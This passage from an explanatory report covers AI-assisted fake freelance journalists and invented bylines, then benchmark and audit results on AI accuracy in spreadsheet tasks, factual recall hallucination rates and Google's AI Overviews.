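Sutherland also told Hune-Brown that the quote was "the sort of thing I might say". The journal's editor, Joshua King, said the quotes had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected from those people. Plausibility is therefore almost useless as a test, since a quote that a model invents for an expert with published opinions will tend to resemble those opinions.

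Even asking the person quoted doesn't always establish whether a quote is real. Sally Augustin, who also appeared in the Dwell article, didn't remember speaking to Goldiee and found no emails from her, but couldn't be sure. She didn't mind the quote, since it sounded exactly like her. A recording or a dated email would have been better evidence than her memory.

Hune-Brown arranged a video call with Goldiee, but she changed it to voice only ten minutes beforehand. She said she lived on "Bloor", one of Toronto's main streets, and that her personal assistant had interviewed Martin. When he mentioned that he had written to the Scottish professor, she hung up. Dwell, Outrider, the Guardian and the Scottish journal took her articles down as he contacted editors.

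Some of Goldiee's work may have been honest. An actor's publicist confirmed that she had interviewed him for Vogue Philippines, and one clumsy but apparently heartfelt essay dates from six months before the release of ChatGPT. Hune-Brown came to believe that she is a real person who lives in or comes from Nigeria. If he is right, the byline could be genuine even though much of the reporting was not, and a passport check would not have flagged her.

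The lifestyle site PS had already removed two of Goldiee's articles. Its former editor Nancy Einhart remembered them as borrowing far too heavily from other people's work, and she told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor in a couple of months to ask about Goldiee. At least three editors had doubts, but each was investigating alone while other publications kept buying her stories.

### The same tricks in 2026

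In the next well-documented case, the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet, published an opinion column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026. The author later sent an invoice in a different name, which prompted the opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, to recheck the author's emails. He found that the social media links led nowhere and the portrait was AI-generated. He then searched for the author's name together with a company from the résumé and found an editor who had detected the same writer's deception before publishing anything.

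Edwards could have done all of this before running the column, probably in less than half an hour. He says the text had not seemed unusual. Once he knew what to look for, he found a batch of AI-generated columns from other fake authors among recent submissions, and he pulled three that he had planned to publish.

A search of this kind would not have helped the journal Science. On 19 June its news section published a story about how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist who had not written it. Anyone who looked her up would have found a real career covering this kind of subject.

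Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reconstructs the deception from Williams's posts. The impostor emailed scientists Williams had known for years to ask for quotes, and one found the tone confusing. In August the impostor pitched a story to Nature. Two experienced editors there, one of whom knew Williams personally, realised something was wrong only after several rounds of emails. Nature's Brendan Maher told Williams, who posted a warning on LinkedIn. An editor at Science saw it, and on 16 September the journal, which had already paid the impostor, replaced the impostor's story with a statement about the impersonation.

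Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) calls the story accurate, although Cutts reports that two of its quotes came from other writers' published stories. A fact-checker who only compared the science with the research papers might well have passed it. Asking for notes or recordings of each interview would have been more likely to catch the problem, because the impostor presumably had none for the two recycled quotes.

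Science's staff and the sources had dealt with the impostor only by email. They could have protected themselves by getting contact details from somewhere the stranger didn't control, as people do to avoid fraudulent helplines. An editor could have written to the address on a journalist's own website, or asked a colleague who had worked with Williams to ring her. A detector called Pangram rated the impostor's emails as AI-written, but Cutts notes that there is no conclusive proof, and the deception would have worked just as well with emails typed by hand.

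Williams wondered how many editors had made a mental note to avoid her. Blanchard's editors lost money and some credibility, but an impostor can also harm a working journalist who did nothing wrong and may never hear about the rejected pitches.

In September 2026 several Canadian websites removed articles by "Daniel Robson". Policy Options (2026), a Canadian public policy magazine, took its article down because it could not resolve concerns about the contributor's identity. *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* (Kestler-D'Amours, 2026) reports that the sites said they could not verify the writer and thought AI had probably generated him. The motive may have been political. According to Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026), whoever was behind the name used it against critics of Morocco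 and dealt with the publications almost entirely by email. Payment checks are unlikely to stop a propagandist, who can write for free.

### Publishers that invent their own reporters

Sometimes the publisher deceives readers. In *'AI correspondents'* (2026), Canadian HR Reporter describes a news website with three AI journalists, one presented as an Inuk reporter covering Nunavut, the mostly Inuit territory in northern Canada. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) describes We News, whose Quebec correspondent "Geneviève Tremblay" had been covering several stories a day. When the agency tried to contact the site's reporters and editors one Friday in October, it received an error message for each one.

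Older publications have also used fake author profiles. Tobitt lists three gaming sites, including The Escapist, where a search marketing agency took over and replaced staff with AI writers that had false biographies and pictures. In 2023 Futurism found a Sports Illustrated product reviewer's portrait on a site that sells AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher blamed an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, which said people had written the reviews under pen names. Two of Futurism's sources said AI had produced at least some of the content.

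An invented Inuk reporter gives readers the impression that someone lives in Nunavut, knows people there and can be held to account for mistakes. A false name matters less on a volleyball review, which can still be accurate, and pen names are often harmless. An editor's identity check can't help when the editor's own employer invented the reporter. Readers can look for evidence that the person has appeared in public, or run a reverse image search on the portrait, though the search won't find other copies of a newly generated face.

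### What gave the writers away

Payment details exposed both Blanchard at Wired and the Mississippi columnist, but only after publication, because freelancers usually invoice last. It would take editors almost no effort to collect these details when they commission a piece, and doing so would have stopped both articles, or at least prompted questions earlier.

A well-written pitch was weak evidence of a writer's honesty. Hune-Brown suspects that Goldiee's appealed to him because a model had rearranged his own call for ideas. Quick, friendly replies were no better, and could even be a reason for doubt. One writer, told that a 3,000-word article contained impossibilities, sent the anonymous editor a new draft about three hours later. The Toronto magazine The Grind, which delayed its food issue in June 2025 over suspected AI stories, learned to notice eloquent pitches followed by awkward emails.

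Blanchard's earlier articles did the most to mislead people, because she used them to win over new editors. Each outlet that skipped its checks made the next one more likely to skip them too. One editor rejected her after discovering that she had pasted her name over the real authors' names on two academic papers. He admitted that he might have been fooled if he had first seen her bylines in well-known outlets.

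Refusing a video call is suspicious, but joining one proves only that the person exists. Krichel (2026), in *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?*, describes three near-identical pitches that reached editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, within three minutes. Two of the senders supplied the same portfolio website, which listed a row of zeros as its phone number. Krichel expected the man she was dealing with to miss their video call, but he turned up. On a second call, he said that he lived in Nigeria and, when asked about his reporting, that he didn't plan to speak to any sources. An identity check would not have revealed that he didn't intend to do any reporting.

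Looking up the people quoted is quick, and it would have raised doubts about several of Blanchard's articles. But many ordinary people have little presence online, so failing to find someone doesn't prove fabrication, though it is a reason to ask for contact details. Invented experts can also have online profiles. Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that news outlets quoted one such expert, a supposed art therapist, more than 30 times.

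### New rules, and what they cost newcomers

The Local now asks all its freelancers for annotated drafts, with notes showing where the material came from. The Grind says it vets new writers and checks facts early. Sophia Epstein, who edited the technology magazine Digital Frontier until it stopped publishing, began asking writers for identification from their interviewees. Undark, a science magazine, makes contributors tick a box confirming they have read its ban on AI-generated text, but its editor, Tom Zeller Jr., writes in Columbia Journalism Review that the box hasn't made any difference.

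The Mississippi Free Press now focuses on recruiting through local networks and covering subjects close to home. Neither Hune-Brown nor Jimmy Thomson, editor-in-chief of Canada's National Observer, has put out an open call for pitches since their encounters with suspect writers. Thomson had commissioned a feature about holiday rentals in Indigenous territories, and told Krichel that it came close to publication. He dropped it after receiving a draft that had unnamed sources and no characters, and that several detectors rated as mostly AI-written. He later found that the writer's name matched one from the Business Insider affair.

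All of these measures make life harder for some honest writers, but not equally.

| Check | Who would have failed it | What could get past it | Honest writers it makes things harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment details before commissioning | Blanchard, the Mississippi columnist | A writer who wants no fee, or has an account in the right name | People in countries that the publisher's payment system doesn't serve |
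| A video call about how the writer will do the reporting | The man who pitched to The Tyee | A confident liar who knows the subject | People with poor connections, or who are less fluent in speech than in writing |
| Contact details and notes for each interview | Blanchard, Goldiee | A personal essay with no interviews | Writers whose sources need anonymity |
| Contact through an address found independently | The false Caroline Williams | An invented writer with a convincing website | Beginners with no public profile |
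| A recommendation from a known colleague | Probably most of them | A writer who has already fooled the colleague | Anyone without contacts |

Of these options, relying on recommendations takes an editor the least effort and is the most unfair to outsiders. Hune-Brown calls the retreat to familiar names "pretty tragic", because a strong pitch used to give a chance to people who hadn't attended prestigious journalism schools. Maher, at Nature, hates the effect on junior writers, since he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. Nobody has measured how much work newcomers have lost. Krichel cites a Reuters Institute study by Marina Adami, based on replies from 45 freelancers and editors. Some reported less work because of AI, some more and some no change.

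Distance is a particularly awkward warning sign. Hune-Brown advises editors to be wary when a writer lives in a different country from the story. This is reasonable for a feature about Toronto restaurants, but as a general rule it would count against an honest reporter in Lagos or Karachi who can interview people by phone and has more to gain from a Canadian fee than most Canadians do. Hune-Brown now meets new writers for coffee more often, but this favours people who live nearby. It isn't foolproof either, since Goldiee had also introduced herself months before her first pitch.

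Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where writers could verify their identity and then send pitches to editors. This would spare small magazines from repeating the same checks. It might also give them a place to share warnings, which they didn't have when three editors separately asked about Goldiee. But Thomson wants the portal to show that a writer "does real work", and if that means requiring a list of published articles, it would exclude beginners and might not have caught Blanchard.

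Annotated drafts seem fairer because they test the reporting rather than the reporter's connections. A beginner who has recorded three interviews can supply the recordings from anywhere. Editors then have to open the notes and contact some of the people in them. Hune-Brown spent two weeks on Goldiee before he spoke to her. When he returned to the other pitches in his inbox, he thought some were probably from promising young writers, but he couldn't bear to read the rest to find out.

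## Controlled tests: AI on spreadsheet tasks and hard factual questions

Unlike case reports, controlled tests can show how often AI gets answers wrong. On spreadsheet tasks, the results depend heavily on whether the model generates a number directly or writes a formula or program to calculate it.

### One table, worked both ways

Suppose a pottery shop keeps this (invented) table and wants its total sales including tax.

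| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product | Units sold | Price | Tax rate |
| 2 | Mugs | 120 | £8 | 20% |
| 3 | Bowls | 45 | £14 | |
| 4 | Plates | 310 | £11 | |
| 5 | Jugs | 28 | £22 | |

The correct answer is £6,739.20, which is £5,616 of sales plus 20%. A model that generates the answer as text might output £6,793.20 instead. Excel's COPILOT function generated answers this way, which is probably why ICAEW's test projection was slightly wrong.

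The model could instead write =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)*(1+D2). This formula multiplies each product's units by its price, adds the results and applies the tax. Excel does the arithmetic, so the model can't make calculation slips, and the total stays the same on every recalculation. But the model still has to choose the cells and the method, and it can get either wrong.

| Error | Formula | Result |
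|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B4,C2:C4)*(1+D2) | £6,000.00, because the jugs are missing |
| Wrong logic | =SUM(B2:B5)*AVERAGE(C2:C5)*(1+D2) | £8,299.50, because every item gets the average price |
| Typed constant | =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)*1.2 | £6,739.20, which is right until the tax rate changes |

Excel shows no error message for any of these. If the shop changes D2 to 15%, the correct formula gives £6,458.40, while the formula with the typed constant still gives £6,739.20. Anyone who clicks on the cell and knows what to look for can at least see all three mistakes.

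A wrong formula can also produce the right number. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) that had to add up four quarters of results. The range in its formula was off by one quarter, but the quarterly values were so close that the answer matched the expected one, and a grader who compared only the numbers would have passed it.

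Some agents calculate correctly outside the spreadsheet and then paste in the results. Yen and colleagues saw Claude's web version do this for a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows. The pasted values were correct, but nobody could trace them, and they would not update if an assumption changed. ChatGPT for Excel and Claude for Excel also tended to paste values. Pasted numbers are harder to judge because they look the same whether a program calculated them or a model generated the digits.

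### Questions from Excel forums

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used spreadsheet test, has a grading rule that addresses part of this problem. The test contains 912 questions that people had asked and solved on four Excel forums and blogs. For most of them, annotators made two more copies of the spreadsheet with different data, including awkward cases such as an empty cell that should contain a zero. The model writes code to solve the task, and the graders run that code on every copy, so an answer that fits only the original file fails on the others.

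The hard score counts a task only if the code works on every copy. The soft score gives partial credit, so code that works on two copies out of three earns two-thirds of a point. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a hard score of 15% and a soft score of 18%. Microsoft's Copilot in Excel had a soft score of 20% on a small sample that the researchers tested by hand.

Four Excel experts tried 50 of the tasks and fully solved 31, a hard score of 62%. Their soft score was 71%. They had to write formulas or code rather than fill in the answers, and they finished within a day, so experts with more time might do better.

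In September 2025 Microsoft announced Agent Mode, a version of Copilot that edits a workbook in several steps. A leaderboard reproduced by Shortcut, which sells a competing agent, lists Agent Mode at 57.2% and Shortcut at 59.25%. It marks Agent Mode's result as unverified, meaning the benchmark's team had not run the test.

By June 2026 the top score on all 912 tasks was 73.46%, from the Chinese office software WPS. GMT8 Press' *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (2026) presents this as the first time that WPS's agent had beaten human experts. Whether that is right depends on which human score is used. The benchmark's website, which Ma and colleagues maintain, had previously listed a top score of 70.48%, already well above the experts' hard score of 62%. Against the soft score, WPS's lead is about two points, or one task in 50. With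 so few tasks, the experts' score could easily be off by ten points either way.

The highest published scores are on a verified subset of 400 tasks. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* ranks its own product second, behind Tetra-Beta-2 at 94.25%. Some of the gap between 73% and 94% probably comes from faulty reference answers in the full set, though the products tested also differed. Reference answers can be wrong even after checking. The benchmark's team accepted GPT for Work's objections in four cases and changed the product's score.

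GPT for Work considered 11 of its failures to be real mistakes, including a missing dollar sign in a formula. It ran the 11 tasks ten times each, and seven of them succeeded at least half the time. The company takes this as evidence of random variation rather than a lack of ability. That seems right, but it also means that some tasks the product passed might fail for a user who runs them only once.

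These results support letting a program do the calculations. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports that an agent that can recalculate the sheet as it works scored 91.25% on the 400 tasks. His company, GRID, makes the engine, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the conclusion is also consistent with the pottery example, because a model that can see the recalculated result may notice that it is wrong.

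### Whole workbooks

A forum question usually concerns one formula or table, whereas a business workbook may have dozens of sheets that depend on each other. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests AI on workbooks of this kind, with 321 tasks based largely on company reports and filings. Finance experts removed parts of finished workbooks, introduced errors into others, and wrote instructions for restoring them. An average task involves almost 12 sheets and changes to nearly 600 cells. Some tasks require charts, which another model grades. For the rest, every cell in the workbook has to match the correct version.

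The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly edited 77% of the cells that needed changing but got only 35% of whole tasks right. When building financial models, it got 90% of cells right but only 34% of tasks. Someone who spot-checked a few cells in each workbook would find most of them correct and could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the workbook was fine.

Repairing errors was much harder. Without being told where the errors were or what kind to look for, Claude Opus 4.6 fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks. It corrected about 40% of the cells affected by typed constants and 27% of those affected by wrong averages. This matters for anyone who plans to have one model check another model's spreadsheet.

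In one failed task, Claude filled in a bank's financial model with textbook formulas, such as dividing total equity by the number of shares to get book value per share. The formulas were right in general, but their cell references did not match the workbook's rows. Excel calculated the formulas as written, and only 4% of the required cells came out correct.

These results date from March 2026. Several stronger models have come out since, and MBABench includes some of them. Its tasks come from financial modelling competitions and a professional training course, and the agent has to build a whole workbook rather than complete an existing one. A grading model marks the workbook's accuracy, formulas and layout. It agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 judgements. The best score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard ones, which Yen and colleagues describe as too difficult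 for recent graduates without help from experienced modellers.

The researchers also found that the same models did considerably better in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own products than in a simpler system they had built. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the software around it, and it may not apply to another spreadsheet tool that uses the same model.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as right | Human comparison | Best published score |
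|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, full set | 912 forum questions | Correct results on every copy of the file | 62% hard, 71% soft, on 50 tasks | 73.46% (June 2026) |
| SpreadsheetBench, verified subset | 400 of the forum questions | Correct final spreadsheet | The experts' scores come from the original tasks | 94.25% (2026) |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | 321 business tasks | Every cell matches, with separate marking for charts | Two experts solved each task to validate it | 34.89% (March 2026) |
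| MBABench | Workbooks from competitions and training | A grading model's marks for accuracy, formulas and layout | Medium-hard tasks are too hard for recent graduates alone | 92.4 on easy tasks, 72.6 on medium-hard ones (2026) |

The table shows why there is no single accuracy figure for AI on spreadsheets. Scores of 94% on forum questions and 35% on whole workbooks can both be right, and the difference depends at least as much on the length of the task and how answers are marked as on the models.

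### A year of bookkeeping

Errors can also build up over time. In 2025 the New York company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tests whether models can "close the books", the monthly routine of recording every transaction, comparing the records with bank statements and settling the balances. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the test uses one year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. It compares the models' books with those of a qualified accountant.

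At the end of the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. They became less accurate in later months as earlier mistakes carried forward.

Errors can carry over because each month begins with the balances from the one before. Suppose a customer pays a $5,000 invoice, and the model records the payment as a new sale. Revenue is now $5,000 too high, and the books still show the customer owing $5,000. Next month the model has to reconcile a debt that doesn't exist, and may add a second wrong entry to remove it. If the same customer pays $5,000 every month and the model repeats its mistake, revenue is $60,000 too high by the end of the year.

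A test that starts each task with clean data will miss this. AccountingBench is also limited because it follows only one company. The models might fail in the first month with a business that has more unusual transactions, or handle a very simple business without any trouble.

*Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, published by Accounting Today, reports a newer test in which DualEntry, an accounting software company, gave 19 general-purpose models 101 accounting workflows. The best model was 77.3% accurate. ERP News reports that accuracy was above 90% for classifying transactions and writing journal entries but dropped sharply for more complex work such as the month-end close. DualEntry's co-founder concludes that AI needs controls and validation around it. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells accounting systems, but the conclusion is consistent with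 the other tests. Because the workflows are separate, this test doesn't show how far one mistake would spread over a year.

### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

People were making serious spreadsheet errors long before language models existed. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has been collecting examples for more than two decades. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, a review by Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, covers audits of spreadsheets that organisations use and experiments in which people build a spreadsheet from written instructions. Close to 90% of the spreadsheets in the more careful audits contained at least one error. Even after careful development, about 1% or more of formula cells were wrong.

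Those two figures are consistent. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a workbook with 200 different formulas has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of containing at least one error.

Panko's 1% shouldn't be compared with the 23% of cells that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong. Spreadsheet auditors usually count only the cell where an error begins, while *SpreadsheetBench 2* compares final values, so one bad formula near the top can make hundreds of cells below it wrong. Panko's audits also covered finished spreadsheets, whose makers had had time to find and fix some mistakes, while the benchmark marks the agent's first submission.

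SpreadsheetBench is still the fairest direct comparison, because people and models faced the same kind of task under the same rule. The best agents of 2026 are about level with Excel experts on it or ahead of them. The only test of a year of bookkeeping covers a single company and uses the accountant's books as the answer key, so the accountant can't score below 100%.

People and models also make some of the same mistakes. A person who gets a total wrong has often selected the wrong range or typed a number where a cell reference should be, and a model that writes formulas can make either mistake. Honest people are much less likely to produce a plausible total without doing the addition. When a model writes formulas, its errors are closer to the kind that reviewers already know how to look for.

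### What the spreadsheet tests leave out

SpreadsheetBench reflects the untidiness of real spreadsheets better than most tests. More than a third of its files have several tables on one sheet, and over 40% have tables with missing, incomplete or nested headings. The files also include free text and formatting such as colours. However, the researchers moved the tables and changed some of the data so that models could not rely on memorised forum answers. GPT-4o's soft score was 21% on files with up to 50 rows and 12% on longer ones.

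The requests in these tests are more precise than those people are likely to make at work. Ma and colleagues removed ambiguous posts and those with too many replies, used GPT-4 to rewrite the rest as self-contained instructions, and told the model exactly which cells to fill. The instructions in *SpreadsheetBench 2* average 429 words, and each task must have only one correct solution. Someone at work is more likely to type "add up last year's sales" without saying whether that means the calendar year or the financial year, or whether to include refunds. A test with only one correct solution can't show whether an agent would ask what the person meant, state its assumption, or choose an interpretation without saying so.

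Test designers sometimes choose tasks because models fail them. *SheetBrain* (2025) uses 69 cases that annotators selected from 11 public sources because they were difficult for existing agents. Choosing difficult tasks is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate doesn't estimate how often a tool gets an ordinary sum wrong.

These benchmarks test the tools without users, so they don't measure how many of the errors people would catch. A tool with a 2% error rate may do more harm than one with a 10% error rate if its users have stopped checking and the other tool's users catch nearly every error. The scores also count an obvious mistake, such as a column of error messages, the same as a plausible but wrong total that nobody would question.

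### Hard factual questions

The spreadsheet tests mostly supply the facts the model has to work with. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Omniscience to test how well models recall facts without looking anything up, and whether they decline to answer when they can't. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous.

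The model gets no documents or web search. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model grades each reply. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

The hallucination rate is:

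incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. It measures a tendency to guess rather than the share of all answers that are wrong. That tendency fits the explanation that training and benchmarks reward guessing.

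In a made-up example, two models each get 100 questions. Model A answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and says "I don't know" to 8. Its hallucination rate is its wrong answers divided by all the questions it didn't answer correctly, or 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. Model B answers 30 correctly, gets 14 wrong and says "I don't know" to 56, so its rate is 14 ÷ 70 = 20%. Model B has a third of Model A's rate but gives more wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, A got 13% wrong and B got 32% wrong.

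OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Two of these three measures are enough to work out roughly how many answers out of 100 were wrong.

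| Model | Correct, out of 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | About 57% | About 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Between 65 and 79 | 59% | Between 12 and 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65 | 50% | About 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | About 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | About 2 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where it has the highest net score, 67. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is an estimate based on the statement that only Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. A headline saying GPT-6.2 Astra "hallucinates 59% of the time" would therefore overstate its share of wrong answers by a factor of about three to five, even on questions chosen to be hard.

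The misreading happens in both directions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". That figure seems to be for Carbon's medium reasoning setting, since the high setting has a rate of 11%. If the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, as Voss says, then 4.2% of the remainder is at most about two wrong answers per 100 questions. The 4.2% figure also doesn't show that up to 55 of those 100 questions got no correct answer.

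A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate on the older set of questions, at 1%. On the current set, another very small model is close behind Google's.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts only one point for each wrong answer, which is too little for something like a bank's phone number. If each wrong answer lost nine points, Argon's score would be about 29 and Carbon's about 16, while Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29 and Opus 5.5 to around −90. The order of Fable and the two Gemini models would reverse. This is only a recalculation of old answers, and the models might behave differently if their instructions mentioned the larger penalty, but it shows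 how much the ranking depends on the penalty, which the test's designers had to choose.

The rate can also change when the questions do. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the older set in September, and the rate on the new set was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%. It is unclear why Argon's rate changed so much, but comparing a September rate with a November one is risky.

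Models have improved a lot on this test. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. A year later, Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100, on a version of the test without the easiest questions.

These results don't give an error rate for a search page, because retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks or introduce a fraudster's number the model would not have produced alone. AA-Omniscience's test conditions are closer to those of Excel's COPILOT function before it had web search, though users of that function didn't normally tell the model to leave the cell blank if it was unsure.

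## Audits: how often AI search answers are wrong

Unlike AA-Omniscience, an audit tests the product people use, including its search engine and any false pages the search returns. The best-known audit of Google's AI Overviews found that 9% of answers were wrong, while a large audit of chatbots' answers about news found significant problems in 45%. Both figures can be right because the audits used different questions, tested different products and counted different things as errors.

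### Oumi's audit of AI Overviews

Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building AI models, audited Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. The newspaper published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints its article. Oumi asked Google the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

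*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test in which a program typed each SimpleQA question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and collected the passages its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the one in SimpleQA. HallOumi++, a model Oumi built to detect hallucinations, then checked every claim in the overview against the linked passages.

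An overview counted as correct if it gave the right answer to the question asked, even if it got other details wrong. One that gave the right year for a museum's opening but the wrong street would pass, so the share of overviews with no errors may be lower than 91%.

Oumi could grade an overview only if Google showed one and every link led to a specific passage that the program could find. For Gemini 3, that left 1,609 overviews, or 37% of the questions. With that many answers, chance would move the 91% figure by only a point or two, but the ungraded overviews could have been better or worse than the graded ones.

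The Times also reported that ungrounded answers had become more common, rising from 37% of correct answers to 56%. Webb's figures suggest that the newspaper got the base slightly wrong. To compare the two models fairly, Oumi used only the 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both rounds:

| Result on the 158 shared questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
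| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they become 42% (37 ÷ 89) and 60% (56 ÷ 94). The rise is about the same size either way, and is unlikely to be due to chance even with 158 questions. The drop in incorrect answers on these questions is less certain because it amounts to about eight answers.

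The linked passages supported 67% of the claims in all 1,609 overviews from February. Webb calls an overview trustworthy if it is correct and fully supported, and 39% were. The average overview made three claims. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, all three would be supported in 30% of overviews (0.67³).

"Untrustworthy" is a strong word for the rest, because many unsupported claims are probably true. HallOumi++ has separate labels for claims that are inferred or common knowledge, and Webb doesn't explain which labels counted against an overview. Oumi also compared claims only with the linked passages, so a claim confirmed further down the page would count as unsupported, even though a reader who opened the link could verify it.

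According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources failed to support about one claim in nine in AI Overviews, compared with Oumi's one in three. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest had no citation. Google replied that an overview may combine several pages and the results of several background searches. That could explain a missing link, but it doesn't help a reader check the claim.

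### What the wrong answers looked like

Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave the year as 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. The overview linked to three sources. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter gave no opening date, a travel blog was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987. A careful reader would have found the contradiction on Wikipedia but needed a fourth source to resolve it.

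When asked which year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI overview said there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own list of 165 inductees, which includes him. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism website, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In both cases, a reader could have caught the mistake by opening the link.

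The Times also gives an example from outside the audit. Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were "no credible reports" of it. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly below. Punwasi could see that something was wrong without another search, but only because he looked past the AI answer. SimpleQA uses a fixed set of older questions, so it can't measure how often this happens with recent events.

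### Which objections hold

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Readers of the article also objected that one AI system can't be trusted to grade another.

The complaint about incorrect answers in the benchmark is partly right. Google has published a fact-checked version with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. He treats this as reassuring, and the difference is small relative to 91% accuracy, but three points would be a third of a 9% error rate. The true error rate could plausibly be 6%, which is still far from zero.

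Google is also right that the questions are unrepresentative. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary round, and designed the test for models without internet access, as The Decoder points out. Most everyday searches are probably easier. But SimpleQA also leaves out some harder ones, such as breaking news, badly worded questions and requests for a helpline that doesn't exist. The audit is good evidence that AI Overviews make errors on obscure factual questions whose answers are online, but it can't provide an error rate for Google as a whole.

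Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand, which weakens the objection to AI grading, although Oumi could have answered it better. In 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Webb gives no such figure for the model that graded correctness, and he calls it GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. That model's reliability matters more for the headline error rate of 9%, which a small grading error could change substantially. If the true error rate were 6% and the grader rejected 3% of the correct answers, the audit would report almost 9%. Webb says that Oumi allowed for grading errors in its estimates, but nobody else can check the adjustment without the numbers.

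Google has published a test in which Gemini 3, without search, gave incorrect information 28% of the time. If that test is roughly comparable with Oumi's, search removes about two-thirds of the errors.

Google's AI Overviews can answer a query correctly and then answer the same query wrongly seconds later. An audit that records one answer per question therefore can't show whether a system always fails on 9% of questions or fails occasionally on many more.

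### Tens of millions of errors an hour

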